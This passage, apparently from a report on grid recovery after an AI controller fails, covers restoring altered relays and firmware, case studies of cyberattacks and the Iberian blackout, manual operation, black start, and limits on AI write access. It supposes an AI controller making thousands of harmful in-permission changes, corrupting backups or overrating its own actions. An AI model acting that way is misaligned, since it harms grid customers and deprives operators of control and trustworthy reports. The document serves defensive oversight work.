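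A separate reporting line for the monitor does not have to slow down the shift's work. The monitor and the operator keep the authority to pause the AI immediately. Reviewers on the separate line then assess whether the pause was justified and whether the fault needs wider attention. They should also look at dangerous commands that nobody stopped, because if they reviewed only pauses, a monitor who never intervened would look faultless.

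Senior managers are a harder problem, since every reporting line inside the company ends with them. Ditz and colleagues treat managers' access to the oversight system as one of its entry points. Operators can ask for a written copy of any instruction not to intervene, and the utility can store it in the same protected log as the AI's commands. The overseers also need someone outside the company to report to. NERC's regional bodies accept complaints about breaches of its standards, but there may be no standard that prohibits what a badly behaved AI controller has done.

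## Recovering equipment that a controller has changed beyond remote reach

An operator can reverse most bad commands by sending a new command, but not if the AI controller has changed a device so that it no longer responds to the control room, or so that it responds but no longer protects its line. A crew then has to visit the substation with a laptop, test equipment and perhaps a replacement device.

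There seems to be no public record of an AI grid controller putting equipment beyond remote reach. CISA and its partner agencies describe no such case in their 2025 guidance, although they list longer recovery among the effects of AI whose decisions nobody can explain. The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because AI has controlled grid equipment for only a short time and in few places, and a utility might not disclose a failure. The closest evidence comes from deliberate attacks on ordinary control equipment.

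### Seven ways to lose control of a device

| What has changed | How staff find it | Can they reverse it remotely? | What a crew does on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay settings | Compare the relay's settings with the approved file | Usually, if the relay still accepts their login | Injects test currents and times the trip |
| Control logic, such as a rule against earthing a live line | Compare the program with a stored copy | Often, unless the device has stopped or locked them out | Resets the device, reloads the program and tests each rule |
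| Firmware, a device's built-in software | Check its version and signature, or notice that the device keeps restarting | Only if enough of it still runs to accept an update | Reloads it through a local port or replaces the device |
| Passwords and access rights | A login fails, or an unknown account appears | Only through another administrator account | Resets the device and restores its settings |
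| Communications | Readings freeze or stop | Only over a second link | Repairs or replaces the modem, router or converter |
| Backups | A trial restoration fails or brings back the error | Yes, if an older clean copy exists | Rebuilds the settings from drawings and test records |
| Physical condition, such as burnt insulation | Alarms, oil tests or inspection | No | Isolates the equipment, then repairs or replaces it |

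Wrong relay settings are among the easiest of these changes to reverse but the hardest to notice. Many relays on local networks wait longer to trip when the current is lower, following a standard curve:

t = k × 0.14 / [(I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the current, Iₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and k is a multiplier that engineers choose. Suppose a line normally carries 400 amperes, and its relay has an Iₛ of 600 amperes and a k of 0.1. A fault of 3,000 amperes trips the relay in about 0.4 seconds. If an AI controller raises Iₛ to 2,000 amperes, the same fault takes about 1.7 seconds to trip it. A backup relay further up the network, set to trip after 0.8 seconds, would then act first and cut off all the lines it feeds. Until a fault occurs, the line carries 400 amperes and the operator's screen looks the same with either setting.

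A program can compare every relay's settings with the approved files each night, but this check cannot prove that a relay will open its breaker, because the trip coil may be broken even when the settings are right. To test that, a crew has to isolate the relay, inject a known current and time its response.

Firmware is harder to check remotely because the device itself reports which version it runs, and damaged software may report the wrong one. Backups can also contain the wrong settings. If an AI controller starts changing settings in March, nobody notices until June, and the utility keeps backups for only 60 days, every remaining backup was made after the changes began.

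A controller can cause physical damage without changing any settings, for example by overloading a transformer until its insulation fails. Restoring saved files won't repair the transformer, and a replacement for a large one can take more than a year to arrive. Operators can reroute power around the failed unit in the meantime.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The fullest official account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The team could not examine the technical evidence independently, so it relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations.

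The intruders also corrupted the firmware of converters that linked substation equipment to the companies' networks. Neither field staff nor the manufacturers could repair these devices, so the companies had to replace them. During the recovery, staff found that the passwords to key systems had changed. At one company, the internal telephones to regional offices and substations stopped working.

Power nevertheless returned within hours, because staff switched the network by hand. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The control systems took far longer to recover. On 7 March 2016, almost eleven weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT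 reported that all three companies were still running under constraints.

The companies had no plan for operating with a hostile control system. ICS-CERT credited their quick recovery to their experience with manual operation, and warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. A utility that has let an AI controller do its switching for several years would probably find a similar recovery harder.

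### Central Europe, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut the remote links to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. Enercon said the turbines were in central Europe, not only in Germany, and had a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Evwind reported at the time that the turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output when needed. But Enercon could no longer monitor or maintain the turbines remotely, so owners had to report faults to its service staff themselves.

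By 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that by 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 1,217 wind farms and more than 95 percent of the turbines. Crews replaced damaged hardware at some sites and fitted mobile-phone links at others. Many wind farms had no backup link, which Enercon called a key challenge.

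Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), from the network's owner, reports that valid management commands had overwritten key data in the satellite modems' memory, but that a factory reset could fully restore the modems. Some received a repair over the air. For many others, Viasat found it quicker to send replacements, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. Equipment can therefore be repairable in principle and still need a visit to every site. The modems obeyed valid commands, as they would if an AI controller with the right permissions issued such commands by mistake.

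### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer-security teams, describes remote terminal units that restarted endlessly because their firmware was corrupted and others that failed because their files were missing. In two cases, protection relays shut down and would not restart. The attackers also reset network converters to factory settings, then changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses.

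The local network operators could no longer monitor or control the farms, which kept generating. CERT Polska calculated that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. That finding depends on the season and the size of the sites, so it might not hold for a larger group of farms on a sunny afternoon in June.

CERT Polska gives no recovery time. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, a security company that worked on the incident, said in SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* that engineers had developed a way to repair the RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field.

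A heat-and-power plant serving 50,000 residents recovered faster. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes controllers that had stopped and that staff could not restart without a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their logic from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

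Resetting the controllers was quick, but it erased their logs, which was one reason the investigation took more than three months. The staff, who at first blamed a contractor's mistake, began repairs at about 7:30, but the intruder remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could have damaged a repaired device again. One controller never restarted, even after a reset.

The Polish farms and the Enercon turbines both kept running safely without their remote links. Tonkin's company attributes this to the design of the equipment, most of which stays in its last known state when communications fail. This is safe for a wind turbine that regulates itself, but less safe for a battery that was discharging, because it will soon be empty.

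In all three cases, people wanted to slow the recovery. An AI controller that fails by accident is less likely to lock staff out of every device at once. But the faults it causes may be harder to find than a dead RTU, because it may leave hundreds of devices working normally with slightly wrong settings.

### What an AI controller adds

The controller in the earlier example issues 2,000 commands in each 12-hour shift, or 360,000 over 90 days. Most of these, such as an output target for the next five minutes, have no lasting effect. But if one in a hundred changes a stored setting, the controller makes 3,600 lasting changes, all within its permissions, and after a failure nobody knows which ones to undo.

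Engineers can sometimes find the harmful change quickly by loading the grid's present settings into a simulator, undoing half of the suspect changes and checking whether the problem remains. Each test halves the list of suspects, so 12 tests are enough to find one bad change among 3,600. This works only if a single change is responsible and the simulator reproduces the fault. If two changes cause damage only in combination, the search can identify the wrong change.

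The grid may also have come to depend on the controller's changes. Suppose the controller moved demand onto the line in the relay example, so that it now carries 700 amperes, and sensibly raised Iₛ from 600 to 900. If an engineer restores the old setting on a busy afternoon, the current will exceed it and, by the same formula, the relay will disconnect the line in about four and a half seconds. The engineer has to move the extra demand elsewhere before restoring the setting.

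Undoing every change at once can be worse still. If 500 batteries are each discharging at 1 megawatt, and their old settings would make them charge at 1 megawatt, restoring those settings simultaneously takes 1,000 megawatts away from the grid within seconds, as much as the sudden loss of a big power station.

### What belongs in a known-good state

A known-good state is a trusted record of settings, software and access rights to which staff can return equipment. CISA and its partners advise utilities to establish one for systems that use AI, so that staff know when to restore from a backup. For a substation, a useful record would contain:

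- the settings file for every relay, with the calculation behind it
- the control logic and firmware for every device, including the exact version
- a list of accounts and what each may do, with emergency passwords in a sealed envelope or a separate vault
- wiring drawings, network addresses and the results of the last site tests

The utility needs to keep at least one backup copy offline, on a disk in a safe or on storage that nobody can overwrite, because an AI controller with access to the backups could corrupt them along with the equipment. The utility can also store a cryptographic hash with each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if any setting does. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the utility made it, but not that the settings were right to begin with. To check the settings, an engineer has to load the file onto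 a spare device from time to time and test it.

The record also goes out of date. If a crew replaced a transformer in May, the relay settings recorded in April may be wrong for the new one. Recovery should therefore restore the known-good state plus every change engineers have approved since.

Suppose a comparison finds 420 differences between the devices and the record, and signed work orders explain 260 of them. The remaining 160 are suspect, a far more manageable list than 3,600. The list is shorter partly because a controller may change the same setting many times, while the device keeps only the latest value.

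### A recovery sequence

1. **Withdraw the AI's authority.** The operator pauses the controller at a safe point in any switching sequence, then staff disable its accounts and block its route to the equipment. Pausing alone is not enough, because devices may hold schedules that the controller sent earlier. Staff must cancel those too. The Polish plant shows the risk of starting repairs while whatever caused the damage can still send commands.

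2. **Hold the grid steady.** A simple fallback program or the operators take over the output targets. They postpone planned outages, arrange more reserve generation and avoid unnecessary switching. Where the control room has lost a critical substation, a crew goes there and takes orders by radio or telephone. If the grid has already collapsed, restarting it comes first.

3. **List the changes.** Engineers gather the AI's commands from its separate log, then add the logs of the devices themselves. They copy these before resetting anything. If a line is unprotected or customers have no power, the repair may have to come first, but even then a crew can often spend a few minutes saving a device's memory.

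4. **Compare the devices with the known-good state.** Staff sort the differences into approved changes, changes by the AI and changes that nobody can explain. They treat the unexplained ones as dangerous until somebody has checked them.

5. **Restore in stages.** Protection comes first, because a fault on an unprotected line can destroy equipment. Before each change, an engineer simulates the grid with the new setting and checks that it still meets the N-1 standard. Relays at the two ends of a line often have to agree, so crews change both while the line is out of service. After each group of changes, everyone waits long enough to see that the grid remains stable.

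6. **Verify by independent measurement.** The crew tests the relay with injected current and operates the breaker. The control room then compares its reading with a meter that the AI and its data link do not use.

7. **Decide whether the AI may return.** After an ordinary pause, the operator and shift supervisor can agree on this between them. After a loss of this kind, they should not have to decide under pressure to get back to normal. The head of system operations could decide instead, once protection engineers have signed for the equipment and the independent reviewers have explained the failure. The manager of the AI project would supply evidence but have no vote.

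An AI system could help with steps 3 and 4 by sorting thousands of log entries without touching any equipment. It should be separate from the system that failed, since AI models tend to rate their own actions too favorably. This advisory role would fit Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme, in which people still approve the restoration of service.

When the controller returns to service, it can begin in advisory mode and regain one function at a time. A utility that cannot explain the failure may still be able to show that the equipment is sound, but it has no good reason to expect the controller to behave differently. Restoring only the functions whose effects operators can reverse remotely would limit the damage if the controller fails again.

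### How long the crews need

Suppose an AI controller has changed devices at 300 substations, a utility has 20 crews, and each crew can restore two substations a day:

300 / (20 × 2) = 7.5 days

This assumes that crews work every day, that each visit succeeds and that every van carries the right parts. Small changes to these assumptions change the result a lot.

| Situation | Calculation | Working days |
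|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 300 / 40 | 7.5 |
| One substation in ten needs a second visit | 330 / 40 | 8.25 |
| Eight crews stay at substations to switch by hand | 300 / 24 | 12.5 |
| Snow limits each crew to one site a day | 300 / 20 | 15 |
| Only eight crews can test relays | 300 / 16 | 18.75 |

If each crew works five days in seven, the basic case takes about ten and a half calendar days. The order of visits also matters. If 30 of the substations serve the hospitals, the water pumps and the main power lines, the crews can finish those on the first day by starting with them.

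Getting replacement parts can take longer than the repair work. Suppose 60 of the substations need a new RTU, the utility has 25 in its warehouse, and the manufacturer can deliver 10 a week. The remaining 35 require four weekly deliveries, so the last substations wait almost a month however many crews are available.

Enercon's recovery suggests that 40 sites a day is optimistic. It reconnected about 26 wind farms a day up to 22 March and about 19 a day over the next four weeks, or 23 a day overall. At that rate, 300 sites would take 13 days. The comparison is rough. Enercon's crews had to reach remote wind farms in several countries, but replacing a modem is simpler than restoring and testing a substation's relays.

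### Keeping changes within reach

The most useful preventive measure is to give the AI controller no write access to protection settings. It can still read them and ask an engineer to change one. The same rule should cover firmware, control logic, passwords and backups. None of these needs to change every few seconds, so waiting for human approval does little harm.

Protection is the hardest case because some grids benefit from faster changes. Solar panels and batteries can alter the size and direction of fault currents within a day, so a setting that suits noon may not suit midnight. Many modern relays offer a compromise by storing several complete groups of settings. Engineers calculate and test each group beforehand, and the AI can choose between them but not edit them. A wrong choice can still leave a line poorly protected, but an operator can reverse it with one command, and the possible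 errors are few enough to test.

A software permission can fail if the software that enforces it is faulty or compromised. After the Ukrainian attack, ICS-CERT recommended that utilities enforce monitoring-only access with one-way hardware instead of a read-only setting. Some relays and controllers also have a key switch or jumper that blocks all changes from the network. Using one means a crew has to visit the site for every legitimate update, which is a reason to reserve it for the most important settings.

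Substations commonly also have a switch marked "local" and "remote". In the local position, it blocks commands from the control room so that a crew can work without anyone operating a breaker from afar. It would block an AI controller's commands too, provided that it physically interrupts the circuit instead of signaling the RTU to ignore them. But it also blocks the operator's remote commands, and someone has to be at the substation to turn it. A second switch in the control room that cuts only the AI's connection lets the operator stop the controller immediately without losing remote control of the substations.

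ICS-CERT advised that operators control remote access, limit its duration and treat it like "lock out, tag out", the practice of padlocking a switch before anyone works on the equipment. An AI controller's permission could expire every 15 minutes unless the operator's system renews it. Its orders to devices could expire too, so that a battery returns to a safe local setting if no new command arrives. The utility has to stagger these expiries, because if the 500 batteries in the earlier example all reverted together, the grid would lose the same 1,000 megawatts at once. Spreading the change over half an hour limits the loss to about 33 megawatts a minute.

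Logs need to show which actions were the AI's. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, engineers in step 3 might find thousands of changes under a shared "operator" account and be unable to tell which ones a person made. Each entry should also record the old value as well as the new one, so that engineers know what to restore.

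Firmware verification prevents some permanent damage by having a device check the manufacturer's digital signature and refuse altered software. A CISA alert issued after the Polish attack, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, warned that devices without this feature can suffer permanent damage and told operators to plan for devices that no longer work at all. A signature check would not stop an AI controller from installing a genuine but unsuitable version, so the limit on write access is still necessary.

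Utilities usually decide how many spare devices to keep from the rate at which they fail one by one. If 2 percent of 300 RTUs fail each year, the utility needs about six replacements, and ten in the warehouse looks generous. A bad change sent to every unit of the same model could disable all 300. The number that one fault can affect is roughly

N = c × d

where c is the number of devices that anyone, human or AI, may change in a day, and d is the number of days before staff would notice a fault. With no limit on c, a single night could exceed any affordable stock. If the utility allows five changes a day and compares all its devices with the known-good state every three days, it needs about 15 spares. Crews could then fit them all in a day, with one new RTU at each site.

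## Running the grid by hand and restarting it

While crews repair the devices that a failed AI controller has changed, operators have to keep power flowing. Often they can switch off the AI and carry on with their ordinary screens and automatic generation control. If the same failure means they can't trust those tools either, they have to run the grid by hand. If the grid has collapsed, they have to restart it first.

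### Operating by telephone

The operator calls the substation crew by telephone or radio and names the substation and the breaker to be opened. A crew member repeats the order, and the operator confirms it. The crew member then turns a handle on the panel, checks the breaker's position and reports back. Mistakes can be fatal. Unlike the breaker, the simpler disconnector beside it usually can't interrupt a heavy current, so opening the disconnector first can draw an arc that burns anyone standing there.

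In the control room, somebody marks each change on a paper diagram or on a laptop that the utility keeps off the network. Without a state estimator, engineers type readings they receive by phone into an offline program or look up limits in tables they prepared beforehand.

Operators need wider safety margins when their readings are older. In the runtime assurance example, a 900-megawatt line needed a margin of 50 megawatts because a response took three minutes. That margin allowed 20 megawatts for measurement error and 10 for each minute of growing demand. If crews instead telephone readings every 15 minutes and a response takes another 10, the margin becomes 20 + 10 × 25, or 270 megawatts, and the working limit falls from 850 to 630. Power stations closer to the customers have to supply the difference, and they may cost more to run. If there are too few of them, some customers lose their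 supply.

Dispatch slows down too. An operator who takes two minutes per order can give 30 an hour, while automatic generation control that updates 40 power stations every four seconds sends 36,000. Staff also run short. The 20 two-person repair crews in the earlier example could keep only 10 substations staffed around the clock in 12-hour shifts, leaving nobody to do repairs.

| Function | What people can do without central automation |
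|---|---|
| Clearing a short circuit | Nothing in time; local relays must still work |
| Stopping a sudden fall in frequency | Nothing in time; governors, batteries and load shedding must respond locally |
| Returning frequency to normal | Let one power station correct it and telephone new targets to the others |
| Controlling voltage | Adjust generators and switch reactors or capacitors, if the change is slow |
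| Switching lines and transformers | Send a crew |
| Checking the N-1 standard | Use offline calculations and wider margins |
| Directing thousands of small solar plants and batteries | Rely on settings already in the devices, or disconnect whole local lines |

Small sites are the biggest obstacle to manual operation. An operator can remove a surplus of 1,000 megawatts with five calls if it comes from five 200-megawatt stations, but can't call 200,000 rooftop solar systems of 5 kilowatts each. Disconnecting the local lines would also cut off the customers on them. The practical substitute is to have each device respond automatically. Many European solar inverters, for example, reduce their output when grid frequency rises above about 50.2 hertz. A grid that depends on AI to coordinate such devices therefore needs safe local settings in them before the AI fails.

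### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so a black start begins with the few that don't. Suppose the first is a 400-megawatt hydropower station on a 50-hertz grid.

1. **Divide the grid.** Operators open breakers so that the first generator will not have to supply a whole city at once.

2. **Start the station.** Its batteries power the controls, and stored oil pressure opens the water gates. A gas turbine would typically start with the help of a diesel generator.

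3. **Energise a path.** Operators connect one line after another towards the next power station, so that it can start its own pumps and fans. Engineers call this a cranking path. A long line with no load raises voltage at its far end, by a factor of about 1/cos(0.06° × L) on a 50-hertz grid, where L is its length in kilometres. A 300-kilometre line fed at 400 kilovolts would reach almost 421. Operators therefore prefer short lines, lower the generator's voltage and connect reactors.

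4. **Add customers in small blocks.** A common rule of thumb limits each block to 5 percent of the capacity running, here 20 megawatts. With an inertia constant of 3 seconds, the swing equation gives an initial fall in frequency of 50 × 20 / (2 × 3 × 400), or about 0.4 hertz per second. The governors have under two and a half seconds to respond before frequency reaches 49 hertz and load shedding starts to disconnect customers again. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, so a block that normally takes 20 megawatts may take 40.

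5. **Hold frequency and voltage.** One station corrects the island's frequency while the others follow orders. If two stations tried to do it independently, they could work against each other. Some customers have to stay connected even if others need the power more, because generators run badly with too little load.

6. **Join the islands.** Before closing a breaker between two islands, operators match their voltage, frequency and phase. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the phase difference goes through a full circle every 10 seconds and stays within 10 degrees of zero for only about 0.6 seconds. A synchronising relay usually permits or times the closing, since a badly timed one can damage generators.

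Fifteen blocks of 20 megawatts would restore 300 megawatts. At five minutes each, that takes an hour and a quarter if nothing trips.

### Batteries and telephones that run out

Each substation has a battery that powers its relays, its breakers' trip coils and usually its link to the control room. In NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), companies reported batteries that last 4 to 70 hours, most of them designed for eight. Once a battery is flat, a crew generally has to bring a generator before anyone can safely energise the substation, because without power its relays could not clear a fault.

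Suppose a region has 60 substations with eight-hour batteries and operators can energise five an hour. They reach 40 before the batteries fail, and the other 20 need portable supplies. If the operators first spend three hours working out whether their data is reliable, they reach only 25 in time. Some companies keep portable generators and battery trailers for substations whose batteries run out. One told the study team that its reliability coordinator requires backup generation at every substation on the restoration path.

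Telephones may fail sooner, and operators of black-start stations told NERC that they mostly reach their fuel suppliers by landline, email and web tools. Only one reported having a satellite backup for contacting its main supplier. Several companies assumed that gas would keep flowing in the first stages of a blackout, but the study team found no analysis to support this.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

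The Iberian blackout tested many of these procedures at full scale. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the collapse in *28 April 2025 Blackout* to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid losses of generation in Spain. An AI controller did not cause it. All times below are Central European Summer Time.

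Operators had already dealt with two disturbances that day. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second. From 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the continental grid swung against each other more slowly. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power. An operator could reasonably have thought the trouble was over by 12:32, when the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400-kilovolt network had settled below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

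Voltage then began to climb. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones lost another 208. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption fell just when the grid needed more of it.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
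| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the collapse was complete |

Each loss raised voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage behind the blackout did not qualify as one.

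Spain had unused shunt reactors that could have helped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) estimates that about 58 percent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled voltage down. Because they switched reactors manually, they did not have time to decide to reconnect them and then do it. The panel recommends automatic switching.

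Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further by unloading the lines. The panel's simulations also indicate that more inertia would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronized with Europe's.

The most relevant finding for AI control is that people had only 84 seconds between the first voltage rise and the blackout. An operator asked to approve an AI's voltage commands would have had the same 84 seconds. A well-tested automatic controller might have connected the reactors in time, so the blackout is evidence against keeping fast voltage control manual. It is equally evidence of the risks of automation, because automatic protection disconnected many plants at lower voltages than the rules required, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

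### Sixteen hours of restoration

The collapse cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Neighbouring grids helped quickly. A 400-kilovolt line from France was live again at 12:44 and the connection from Morocco at 13:04, Modern Power Systems reports. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydropower stations began black starts. By 15:30 Spain had eight electrical islands running, according to Power Peak Digest.

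Other attempts to build the grid up from local stations failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's two black-start stations also failed at first. According to ENTSO-E (2025), one succeeded at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the other at 17:26, nearly five hours after it. Power from Spain reached Portugal over a 220-kilovolt line at 18:36 and over a 400-kilovolt line at 21:35.

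Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain at about 4:00. By 7:00, Spain had restored 99.95 percent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). An eight-hour substation battery would have run out at about 20:30, long before either country had restored its grid.

Communication failures were one of the main causes of delay. The transmission operators' voice systems worked, but those of local network companies and power stations failed. Renewable plants that nobody could control upset the balance in the islands, and operators could not see much of the small-scale generation. According to Power Magazine, the panel's remedies include rules for reconnecting solar, realistic black-start tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

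Spain and Portugal also had large neighbouring grids that were still working. Texas has only limited links to its neighbours, so after a total blackout it would depend much more on power stations that can start without electricity from the grid.

### Rehearsals with and without equipment

GridEx VIII, the largest recent exercise in North America, tested plans and communication, not equipment. It ran on 18–20 November 2025 and involved 378 organisations and about 28,000 participants, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Staff at each organisation worked through a simulated cyber and physical attack, while executives and officials held a separate tabletop discussion. The lessons were that reliability coordinators needed better communication procedures, and that companies should compile contact directories beforehand and use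 compatible communication systems.

Participation was 48 percent higher than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. Taking part gives people useful practice, but it doesn't show that any particular generator will start.

Texas held its first black-start tabletop exercise on 11 September 2025, which did not require starting any power stations. State and federal agencies discussed the first 72 hours of a statewide blackout connected with a conflict in the Indo-Pacific, and worked on internal communication, priorities and public warnings.

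The November 2025 review by NERC and its regional bodies, with staff from FERC, was a survey about gas-fired black-start stations, including those that can also burn oil, and the reviewers did not test the stations. Of 79 companies that answered a question about fuel, 42 percent lacked firm contracts for gas supply, transport or both. Only a few of the stations that could start on a second fuel had tried it. Three of the 11 reliability coordinators set a minimum for backup fuel. Most companies used simulators to practise restoration, but the reviewers saw no sign that the simulations included extreme cold.

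The exercises leave out cold weather, which is a serious omission. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 generating units designated for black start, with a capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages. The storm was a harder test than any of the exercises, and operators would need those same units to restart the grid after a blackout in freezing weather.

The US military research programme RADICS used real equipment. It aimed to restore power within seven days of a major cyberattack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. In a 2018 exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, more than 100 people spent seven days on a simulated recovery. Utility operators started with a diesel generator and built cranking paths through a series of substations (Defense One, 2018). CyberScoop reports that they also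 had to synchronise two mock utilities while attacks continued.

The operators could not trust their computers, so they sent people out to operate switches by hand. Researchers also spent most of a day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be a false alarm, according to Landis+Gyr, a maker of electricity meters. Staff could lose time in a similar way after an AI failure if they blamed the AI for every odd reading. Most substation batteries last eight hours, so they could run out during an investigation that long.

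Later exercises were harder. By May 2020 the programme had completed six at full scale, and the last joined three utilities at 13.2 kilovolts, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020). DARPA (2021), which ran RADICS, gives the example of a substation that appears to have power when it has none, so nobody thinks of restoring it. An AI controller with a bad data feed could create the same false picture without an attacker. One tool researchers tried was a separate emergency layer of sensors and communications, as E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* reports.

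RADICS is the best of these tests for the problem of untrustworthy data, but its miniature substations were much easier to energise than a real transmission grid. A short 13.2-kilovolt line does not raise voltage as a long 400-kilovolt line does, and the isolated test system did not have to supply a city's refrigerators switching on when power returned.

### The case for handles and dials

Ukraine's recovery by manual switching in 2015 helped inspire the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The Act set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, which was voluntary for companies. Researchers were to look for weaknesses in industrial control systems and evaluate analogue devices, physical controls and other ways to isolate the most critical systems. The Act did not require utilities to install anything.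 Published measurements of how well the pilot's analogue backups performed are hard to find, so the programme does not show whether they are worth their cost.

The engineering argument for them is good. An AI controller cannot send a command to a handle wired directly to a breaker's trip coil, or rewrite the scale on a mechanical voltmeter. Such devices are also unlikely to fail for the same reason as the software. One gas company in NERC's review has a backup of this kind. Its compressor stations can run on batteries for up to 36 hours, and then a pneumatic controller, which works by gas or air pressure, takes over.

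But analogue equipment wears out, drifts and needs spare parts that fewer companies make. If a hard-wired panel costs $200,000 per substation, fitting 300 substations would cost $60 million, and fitting only the 40 most important would cost $8 million. The panels also would not help operators manage the 200,000 rooftop systems or restore the speed that the utility loses without its central automation.

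Keeping crews in practice may be harder than maintaining the equipment. Having two people spend one day a year operating each of the 40 substations by hand takes 640 working hours, which is affordable. Shared among 40 crew members, that is two days of practice each per year, which is little preparation for switching at night in a storm, particularly for people who have never done it routinely. *Does practice make perfect?*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that full-scale exercises expose gaps between plans and what people manage under pressure, so a written manual is a poor substitute for practice.

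The case for manual controls is strongest at substations on the cranking paths and on the few lines a region cannot do without. There, a utility could keep direct breaker handles, independent meters, printed diagrams and a radio system with its own power supply. Elsewhere, it would probably get more from reliable relays and safe default settings in small devices. The utility could test one of these substations on a calm morning by disconnecting it from central control and having a crew run it by radio until lunch.
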